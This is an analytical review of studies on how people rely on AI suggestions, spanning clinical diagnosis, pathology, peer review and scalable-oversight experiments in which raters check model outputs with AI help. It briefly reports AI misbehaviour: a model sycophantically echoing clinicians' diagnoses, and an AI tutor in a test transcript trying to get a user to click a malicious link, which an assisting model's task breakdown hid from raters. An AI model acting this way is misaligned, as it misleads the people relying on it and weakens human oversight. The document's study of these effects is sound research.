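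The researchers ran this check after noticing the problem in the transcripts. It covered only two of the six patient cases, and another language model decided which diagnoses matched. But the difference in the first comparison, 14 out of 29 against 1 out of 29, is hard to attribute to chance. Everett and colleagues connect this result with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Other researchers have linked sycophancy to training that rewards the answers people prefer.

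This makes the second opinion less useful, because agreement is now weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right. A clinician who enters a wrong diagnosis and then finds it in the model's list may think the model reached it independently. The overlap also leaves less room for new diagnoses, since the model was supposed to list five, and if three matched the clinician's, only two could be new. The model could still have ranked the clinician's diagnoses low or criticised them, so listing them was not necessarily an endorsement.

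The copying also makes the two orders harder to compare, because the decision-first clinicians saw partly copied advice while the suggestion-first clinicians saw independent advice. If the decision-first group did do worse, the copying may be the reason, rather than the clinicians' stubbornness.

The software could keep the clinician's answers from influencing the model by sending it only the case, saving its analysis, and adding the answers afterwards to build the summary page. The price model for the thirty flats doesn't have this problem because the reviewer's estimate is not one of its inputs. A language model that comments on the reviewer's reasons has to read them, so they can always influence it.

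### Explanations shown first

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion with seeing the suggestion first. They recruited 623 members of the public, who judged whether skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease. Each person judged 12 images twice. The decision-first groups saw the suggestion only the second time, while the suggestion-first groups saw it the first time and then reconsidered with it hidden.

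Deciding before seeing the suggestion made no measurable difference to final accuracy compared with seeing it first. The difference was about half a point for the public and 2 points for physicians, although the physicians' results were also compatible with a difference of up to 9 points.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend asking clinicians to decide first, because more people were "deferential" when they saw the AI's suggestion first, meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. Among the public, the share of deferential people was about 8 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who read explanations written by GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can interpret images.

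*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" in physicians. The evidence for that is thin because the study split the 153 physicians into eight groups of about 19, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to about four physicians.

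The measure of deference is also crude. The AI was wrong on only two or three of each physician's cases, and a physician who got all of those wrong could count as deferential, even if they would have made the same mistakes alone. Without AI, the physicians put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. Random assignment should have spread these misclassifications evenly between the two orders, but they still make the comparison noisy.

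Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a design that might avoid some of the trouble. The user would give a diagnosis first, and the AI would then point out other conditions to consider. Adding to an answer may be easier for the user than giving it up.

### Do reviewers cling to their first scores?

Asking people for a first answer could do more harm than good if they then stick to it. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (2024), Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested whether people do this, using 108 researchers and a design that showed how far their scores should have moved.

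The researchers wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart. Half the participants saw the chart working and gave the paper an average of 6.04 out of 10. The other half saw it frozen on its first frame, where the paper's method looked almost useless, and gave an average of 5.52. The experimenter then told this second group that there had been a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and let them revise their reviews. They had no reason to blame the paper for the fault, so without self-anchoring, their revised scores should have matched those of the people who saw the working chart.

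The average rose to 5.91, about three quarters of the way. A separate score for the paper's evidence, on a four-point scale, rose from 1.91 to 2.39, slightly above the other group's 2.35. Neither final score differed significantly from the other group's, so Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of self-anchoring.

Only 28% of participants changed their overall score, but the average needed to rise by just half a point. A low rate of revision shows self-anchoring only if there is reason to think more people should have revised.

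The overall scores are weak evidence either way. The final gap between the groups was so uncertain that it could have been as large as the original gap, which would mean the reviewers had not adjusted at all. The evidence scores are more convincing because the results ruled out a final gap as large as the original. Reviewers who were unsure of their judgment ended with lower scores than their counterparts who saw the working chart (5.62 versus 6.15), but this comparison had only 13 people in each group.

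The experiment also made it easy to change a score. The new information was a plain fact, the reviewer had done nothing wrong, and no colleagues were watching. A model's suggested revision is an opinion that implies the reviewer made a mistake. Reviewers may resist that more, so the experiment doesn't rule out self-anchoring when a model suggests the change.

### When is deciding first worth it?

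Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's suggestion records their initial judgment, but it doesn't teach them to recognise a bad suggestion. If it mainly makes reviewers follow the model less, its effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right.

The radiologists' results give a rough break-even point. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, deciding first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the model was right and raised it by 4 when the model was wrong. If the model is right on a share p of findings, deciding first improves average accuracy when

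4(1 − p) > 2p

which means when p is below two thirds. The model in that study was right on 94% of all findings, so on these figures showing its suggestions first should have been slightly better. The estimates are too uncertain for two thirds to serve as a general rule, but the same reluctance to follow a model costs more accuracy as the model improves.

This calculation treats every error as equally bad. A hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy if deciding first prevented a few dangerous mistakes. To know whether deciding first does this, the hospital would need trials with planted errors.

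A tool also doesn't have to use the same order for every case. It could ask for a decision before showing the suggestion on a random tenth of cases, and show the suggestion from the start on the rest. That tenth would still show how often the reviewer and the model disagree and, once the correct answers are known, which of them is usually right. Any extra time would be limited to those cases.

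## What happens when the suggested revision is wrong?

Some people accept a wrong suggestion and end up with a worse decision than their original one. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because people make many of the same mistakes as the model without seeing its answer.

### Fifty physicians and one patient

Good suggestions can improve decisions a lot. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor who described feeling oddly tired and short of breath after a walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians also saw the patient's heart trace and answered four multiple-choice questions about risk, urgency and treatment.

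After each answer, the participants consulted a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could revise what they had said. They read a response the researchers had prepared in advance for the first two questions and could question the model directly for the last two.

Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. Many of the gains came from the first question. Only 12% initially chose the right answer on that question, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week.

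Goh and colleagues conclude that physicians will change their minds. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the suggestions, because no group reconsidered its answers without them. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because it received a written summary that mentioned a subtle abnormality on the heart trace, which the physicians had to spot themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the patient's risk score fell in the same category with or without the abnormality.

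The study also found no sign that the suggestions introduced racial or gender bias. Physicians' scores rose by 0.72 of a point out of four when the patient was a white man and by 0.70 when the patient was a Black woman. But with only 25 physicians per group and a single case, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The initial gap between the groups also persisted. Physicians who saw the white man scored 16 percentage points lower than the other group before seeing the suggestions and 15 points lower afterwards.

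When the researchers tried the same case on ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the wrong answer that most of the physicians had started with. In those instances, a tool that shows the model's answer only when it disagrees with the physician would have shown nothing to most of them. It would have suggested that the few who had correctly chosen the emergency department switch to the stress test.

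### Errors planted on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

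Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate how much each wrong recommendation lowered scores, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on sound recommendations, physicians facing a planted error must have scored about 62%, 23 points lower. By the same calculation, their first-choice diagnosis was still right about 62% of the time, though some may never have looked at the recommendation. These estimates would be wrong if the planted errors also made physicians distrust the sound recommendations.

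Both groups had AI, so the trial can show how much worse physicians did with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but not whether they did worse than they would have alone. If they would also have scored 62% on those cases without AI, the wrong recommendations failed to help but did no harm. The comparison therefore doesn't establish the trial's conclusion that the errors degraded performance "by inducing automation bias".

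A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This presumably refers to the odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

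### Mistakes that people share with the model

A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the model may have copied it or reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate how often each happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, who all had hard-to-diagnose conditions. A program built on GPT-4o listened to every conversation and generated possible diagnoses, but the doctor could see these suggestions only in some consultations, chosen at random.

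When the program's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. Doctors who could not see it gave that diagnosis 39% of the time, so about 70% of the apparent copying would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference may reflect over-reliance, but it could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The overlap isn't surprising, because the program's only input was what the doctor and patient said. If the doctor didn't ask about a symptom, both the doctor and the program lacked that information. The same problem could affect any tool that relies on information the reviewer has gathered.

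Despite the wrong suggestions, doctors with the program did better overall. They included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses in 75% of cases, compared with 62% for doctors without it. That comparison favours the program because the doctors without it couldn't look anything up. One of the study's authors is also affiliated with the company that makes the program.

### Does a weight of 0.51 deserve to be called anchoring?

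The model in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where participants' weight of advice averaged 0.51, was often wrong. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's figure on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict each final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's figure. Across all images, the first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44.

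| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The researchers describe this as a moderate anchoring effect that became stronger under time pressure. But they calculated the weight of advice with a variant of the usual formula:

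|final − initial| / (|final − suggestion| + |final − initial|)

This version always falls between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 60%, and two weeks later the pathologist estimates 30%. The estimate has moved away from the AI's figure, yet the formula gives a weight of 0.25.

The two-week gap makes this a serious problem, because the pathologists were making a fresh estimate, which would have differed from the first even without AI. If they had never seen the AI's figure, and the first estimate, the second estimate and the AI's figure were independent guesses of equal quality, the second estimate would on average be as close to the AI's figure as to the first estimate, and the formula would give 0.5. The weights in the statistical model have a similar problem, because the AI's figure carries information about the true percentage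 and would help to predict a pathologist's new estimate even if the pathologist had never seen that figure.

People repeat their own habits, so their second estimates should be closer to their first ones than this example assumes. The drop in error also suggests that the AI influenced them. But without a group that estimated the images twice with no AI, we can't tell how much of the 0.51 is due to that influence. The effect of the countdown is uncertain for the same reason. People's first estimates were less accurate under time pressure, which could by itself have made their later estimates look closer to the AI's.

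Suppose, though, that the pathologists did give the AI half the weight. The earlier formula for the best weight shows that whether this was too much depends on the AI's accuracy. The pathologists' average error fell from about 14.4 points to 12.0. If their errors and the AI's were independent and centred on zero, equal weighting would produce that drop when the AI's typical error was about a third larger than theirs. The best weight on the AI would then have been 0.36, which would have reduced the error to about 11.5. Under these assumptions, the excess weight added only about half a point to their average error.

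The pathologists could have gained more by choosing when to rely on the AI. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The pathologists gave it less weight when it was worse, but still gave it some.

A common kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and a pathologist who overestimates the share may send off a sample that produces a false negative. In 67 of the paper's 560 assessments with AI, the pathologist switched from their own side of this threshold to the AI's. Of these switches, 29 were helpful and 38 were harmful.

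Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones even though the average error fell. This can happen because a revision can bring an estimate closer to the true figure but move it across the cutoff for the DNA test. If the true figure is 30% and a pathologist moves from 45% to 24%, the error shrinks from 15 points to 6, but the second estimate is worse for the test because it puts the sample on the wrong side of the cutoff.

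The paper's automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 harmful switches divided by all assessments. That total includes assessments where a harmful switch was impossible because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the rate among the remaining assessments must be higher. Some of the 38 switches may also be ordinary changes between two estimates made two weeks apart.

### Do reasons expose a bad suggestion?

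A language model can give reasons for its suggestion. Those reasons might reveal a mistake, or they might make it more convincing.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found the first effect more plausible. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

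| Format of the suggestion | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically clear. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. But GPT-4 also got one more case right out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a plain diagnosis, and the radiologists' gains follow the same order as the model's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points, and up to 5 of those could come from better advice. The plausible range for that difference started at 0.3 points, so the explanations themselves may have added nothing.

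A fairer comparison would keep the diagnosis the same and change only the explanation. In a large experiment, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. They found that explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and that decisions were not meaningfully more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone.

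In Xu and colleagues' skin-image study, members of the public showed the same pattern. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a written explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. A wrong answer without an explanation reduced accuracy by only 14.6%.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a quite different result with questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for applicants to US law schools. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with its correct answers 89% of the time, compared with 63% for people who saw only its answers. They also recovered from its wrong answers more often (48% against 28%). These figures imply that the model was right on 60% of questions. People who saw explanations scored 72.5%,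 so they must have done more than copy its answers.

The difference may come from how easily people can check the reasons. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a careful reader can test each step of the argument. Someone with no medical training who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the picture, but may not know what counts as irregular.

### Rejecting a good idea

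In late August and September 2026, trade and business sites reported that AI explanations could lead people to worse decisions. The reports were based on a field experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). At MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 health proposals should go on to the next round. Some decisions were made without AI, some with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale.

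Screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation than screeners without it, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), screeners followed recommendations with rationales 12 percentage points more often than those without on subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgment. There was no significant difference on objective criteria.

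In the 2025 paper, screeners given AI recommendations made better decisions than those without AI, and adding rationales did not improve them further. In the current version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because people who saw rationales rejected more proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). The panel's view is only an opinion, since nobody yet knows which ideas will succeed.

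Wrong rejections are especially hard to correct at this stage. Someone will look at a weak proposal again in the next round if a screener passes it, but if a screener rejects a good one, the mistake may never be discovered.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale to read. Closer inspection may have helped them find faults in the recommendation, or screeners who already doubted it may have clicked more.

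### Who answers for the decision?

People might check a suggestion more carefully if they expect to be blamed for a mistake. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 physicians, who diagnosed ten written cases before seeing advice from GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in most of these trials. The physicians could revise a diagnosis if it differed from the model's.

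Before starting, the physicians read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers, and prompts reminded them of it during the task. One group had full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the developers. In a third, "dynamic" group, the reminders focused on the points where physician and AI disagreed. A control group had no assigned division of responsibility.

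The dynamic group's final diagnoses were right 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the control group. The full-responsibility group did about as well as the control group, at 60%. The equal-responsibility group scored only 50%, though that shortfall could be due to chance (p = 0.07). So physicians apparently benefited from having their attention drawn to responsibility at the moment of disagreement, but not from being told that they were fully responsible.

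With 24 physicians per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Final accuracy doesn't show whether the dynamic group rejected more wrong suggestions or accepted more right ones. The physicians read the statement before the first case, so it may also have changed how carefully they made their initial decisions.

### Who is most at risk?

Inexperienced people seem to be more easily misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% with correct suggestions to 20% with wrong ones. For very experienced radiologists it fell from 82% to 46%,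 a smaller but still large drop. As in the Pakistani trial, these figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones and don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

In the pathology study, too, the measured weight on the AI's figure was about 0.18 lower for participants with more than 15 years' experience than for those with less than five. But the least experienced group had only two participants. Experienced pathologists may also give more consistent estimates when they see an image twice, which would lower the measure even if the AI influenced them just as much.

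Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI, but those who were more confident when working with it relied on it more. The second finding doesn't show that confidence causes over-reliance, because seeing an AI figure close to their own could have made pathologists more confident.

Some people also prefer to leave decisions to others. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to judge whether statements about food were facts or myths. Each person could consult ten answers from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, four of which were wrong. People who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring the tendency to pass decisions on consulted the AI more, spent less time reading its explanations and said they relied on it more. Careful decision-makers spent longer on the explanations. These are correlations, and self-reported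 reliance doesn't show how many wrong answers people accepted.

Trust in AI may matter too. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes logic-puzzle experiments in which people with higher trust in AI were more likely to adopt a chatbot's judgment as their own.

Expertise does not always protect people. At MIT Solve, the AI's recommendations affected experts and non-experts similarly. But "expert" there meant one of the programme's employees, sponsors or reviewers, who might know little about health.

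The people most at risk from wrong suggestions may also benefit most from correct ones. A novice who defers to a good model can make better decisions than a confident novice who ignores it.

### How rare must wrong suggestions be?

Suppose the tool deals with yes-or-no decisions and shows a suggested revision whenever the model disagrees with the reviewer. One of the two must be right. Let q be the share of suggestions that are wrong, and let c be the cost of a harmful switch divided by the benefit of a helpful one. Accepting every suggestion pays on average if

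q < 1 / (1 + c)

If all errors matter equally, accepting a model's suggestions helps on balance only if fewer than half of them are wrong. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a sensible reviewer would be much more cautious about suggestions that change "cancer" to "clear" than about the reverse. Accepting changes from "cancer" to "clear" helps only if fewer than one in ten are wrong, whereas accepting changes from "clear" to "cancer" helps as long as fewer than nine in ten are wrong.

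The model's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to q, because the reviewer sees a suggestion only when the model disagrees with their decision. The next table assumes a model that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently of the reviewer.

| Reviewer alone | Cases with a suggestion | Suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% right | 34% | 21% |
| 85% right | 22% | 39% |
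| 90% right | 18% | 50% |
| 95% right | 14% | 68% |

If a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time should refuse most of its suggestions unless they can tell which ones are good. A reviewer who is right only 70% of the time would do better to accept them all.

Real reviewers accept some suggestions and refuse others, so experiments can give a more realistic estimate of how often the AI can be wrong before its suggestions do more harm than good. In the skin-image study, suggestions with explanations raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the suggestions helped on average as long as the AI was wrong on fewer than 39% of images, since 13.4 / (13.4 + 21.1) is 0.39.

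How often recommendations could be wrong and still help on average depends on how the physicians in the Pakistani trial would have scored alone, which is unknown. If they would have scored 75%, recommendations would have helped on average as long as fewer than 43% were wrong, but at 80% that limit falls to 21%. Both limits use the estimated score of 62% on cases with planted errors.

Such thresholds assume that people check suggestions equally well however often the suggestions are wrong, but research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* suggests that people check less carefully when errors are rare. Checking takes effort, and when nearly every suggestion is right, that effort seldom finds an error, so an organisation has to pay more to keep people vigilant.

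More errors can get through with a better model, but only if reviewers' vigilance drops enough to outweigh the model's improvement. Suppose a model makes 10 wrong suggestions in every 1,000 cases and reviewers accept 40% of them, so 4 get through. If the model improves to 5 wrong suggestions and reviewers stop checking, all 5 get through. If it improves to 2, fewer get through than before even if reviewers accept every suggestion.

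## Which forms of assistance help people catch a model's mistakes?

People seem to catch more of a model's mistakes when an assistant shows them evidence they can read for themselves and withholds its own conclusion. Verdicts and explanations tend to raise accuracy when the assistant is right, but they can lower it a lot when the assistant is wrong. In the largest study here, the benefit of evidence was modest and disappeared as the raters gained practice.

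### Checking a model with a model's help

Companies that build language models pay people to rate what the models write. They use the ratings to train the models to give better answers and to check whether a model is safe to release. As the answers get harder to judge, some researchers give the raters an AI assistant. This is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

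Deference does more harm here than it did with the thirty flats. A reviewer who copies a good price model still gets good prices, but a rater who copies the assistant adds nothing, because the company could have used the assistant's verdict directly. Suppose a chatbot writes a false sentence and an assistant built on the same model calls it accurate. If the rater agrees, training rewards the false sentence, and the company records it as approved by a person.

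The rater is therefore most useful on cases the assistant gets wrong. Most studies of this work don't record the rater's initial decision, so nobody can calculate the two reliance rates exactly. These studies instead compare people who had help with people who had none, separately for cases where the assistant was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Splitting the work by confidence

The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested people on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was treated as the correct answer.

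The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict, which could range from 50% to 100%.

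Working alone, the assistant was right on 87.7% of sentences, while the 475 online workers who rated the sentences without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the workers.

Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's verdicts on those 280 sentences and the assistant's on the other 1,638. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences than the assistant got alone. The combination achieved synergy without showing anyone a suggestion. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked best on these same sentences, which probably overstates the gain slightly, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the assistant.

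### Nine versions of one assistant

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the assistant could help people on the sentences where it was less accurate than they were. They set up ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a setup called debate. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone with an assistant that it could be wrong.

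The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for the unaided group and four of the nine versions. The 45% is an estimate worked out from the other figures.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67% | 71% | 61% |
| Search results | 69% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and chosen quotes | 73% | 79% | 64% |
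| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 65% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the version that showed search results and quotes clearly beat working unaided. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the assistant was right but made them do much worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

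Raters still relied too much on the assistant when its confidence was also displayed. Those who saw everything were right 84% of the time when the assistant was right, but they did clearly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They followed its wrong verdicts even though the displayed confidence on those sentences never exceeded 62%. Showing a verdict and confidence figure without evidence also caused over-reliance. Showing only a verdict lowered accuracy on the assistant's mistakes by an amount that narrowly missed statistical significance, so it would be unwise to conclude that a verdict alone is safe.

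Quotes may work because they can be useful even when the assistant's verdict is wrong. If the assistant finds the right web page but misreads it, a rater who sees only the quote can still read it correctly. The assistant was counted as wrong when its verdict was wrong, but these raters never saw the verdict, and the quotes they did see may often have been sound. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people can resist misleading quotes. With groups this small, it could also have missed a harm of several points.

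A bonus for accuracy did not stop people from following wrong verdicts either. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, the bonus made unaided raters more accurate, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters with the same bonus.

Which version gives the highest average accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. Based on the figures in the table, showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict beats no help if the assistant is wrong on fewer than about 47% of sentences. The assistant is wrong far less often when it is confident, and on those sentences the fuller versions did better than quotes alone. But the company hardly needs a rater for those sentences, so the display with the highest average accuracy can be the one that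 leaves the person with the least to contribute.

### What practice did to the benefit

Jain and colleagues then repeated the version with quotes, this time with 264 people, to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. Accuracy was 91.3% with these votes on the 280 doubtful sentences and the assistant's verdicts on the rest, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

That comparison is biased in the assistant's favor. The new round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters had more practice than the unaided raters who produced the 89.3% figure.

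A third round, with about 470 people in each of four groups, allowed a fairer comparison. Unaided raters were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Accuracy was 90.3% when raters and the assistant split the work and 90.5% when raters could also see the quotes, a negligible difference. The full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

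Much of the two-point gain from quotes may therefore have come from practice. A company that tested the assistant once, on new raters, would have overestimated how much it helped experienced ones.

### The model's two likeliest answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares a lead researcher with the DeepMind study, tested a wider range of tasks than fact-checking single sentences. Its 1,886 questions came from nine datasets and covered long stories, graduate-level science, web research, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving somebody. The model was GPT-5-mini, from 2025, and 420 online workers answered the questions without its help.

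Splitting the work by confidence barely helped. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best split reached 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence didn't help identify them. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

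Xu and colleagues then showed 46 people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions used for testing, individual accuracy was 38.3% with this help and 28.4% without it, while the model's accuracy was 37.7%. The gain was smaller when answers were combined by majority vote, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the model was wrong, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance.

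It is a milder kind than the one in the fact-checking study, because people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they would have without the suggestions. A second answer makes the list more likely to contain the right one. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the 12-point gap between the two gains could be due to chance. The group without suggestions was also allowed to use other AI tools.

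Xu and colleagues also noticed that people tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct, which they interpreted as anchoring. The observation comes from a handful of questions. If people assumed that the model had put its better answer first, favouring that answer was reasonable. Showing the two suggestions in random order, and telling people that the order was random, would separate the effect of position from trust in the model's ranking.

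To focus people's effort, the same study had the model break each question into about nine smaller tasks, ask people to do the ones it was unsure about, and combine the results into an answer. This scored 26.3%, slightly less than people scored when working on the whole question. It helped with web research, where a question often breaks into separate facts to look up, but it failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test.

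In one of those transcripts, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The assisting model turned the conversation into ten tasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An assistant that chooses what the rater looks at can make the rater miss a problem even without recommending an answer.

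Work on these methods continues at Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by researchers who left Google DeepMind to pursue them.

### Arguments for both answers

Showing people the case for the other side might keep a single recommendation from swaying them too much. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 online participants. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and then gave a new probability. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, written by a language model.

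The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was right on three of the four each person saw. People's final answers were 73% correct if they had read the arguments and 69% correct if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Always copying the model's direct answer would have scored 75%. When the model was wrong, though, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and each person saw only one question that the model got wrong.

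The probabilities allow a rough comparison with the earlier anchoring formula, in which an answer from a model this accurate is 3-to-1 evidence for that answer. On average, people who had not read the arguments multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 5, a β of about 1.5. People who had read them multiplied their odds by about 3, a β close to 1.

This is consistent with the idea that two-sided arguments stop the model from swaying people too much, but does not prove it. Participants knew only that the model was right "most of the time", and what they learned in the conversation may have justified a larger change. The group without arguments also scored better on a standard measure of probability accuracy, because strong confidence in a model that is usually right tends to improve that score.

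Debate brought no benefit in the fact-checking study, but Jain and colleagues compared it with no AI at all. Recchia and colleagues compared arguments for both answers with a conversation in which the model could take one side. Such arguments may reduce the damage from a one-sided recommendation without making people better than they would have been alone. Debate also gave raters in the fact-checking study twice as much text to read as any other version, and they may have ignored it.

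### Looking it up afterwards

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers to check answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, to 48 questions on similar topics. The freelancers gave one probability before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, another after reading them, and a final one after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

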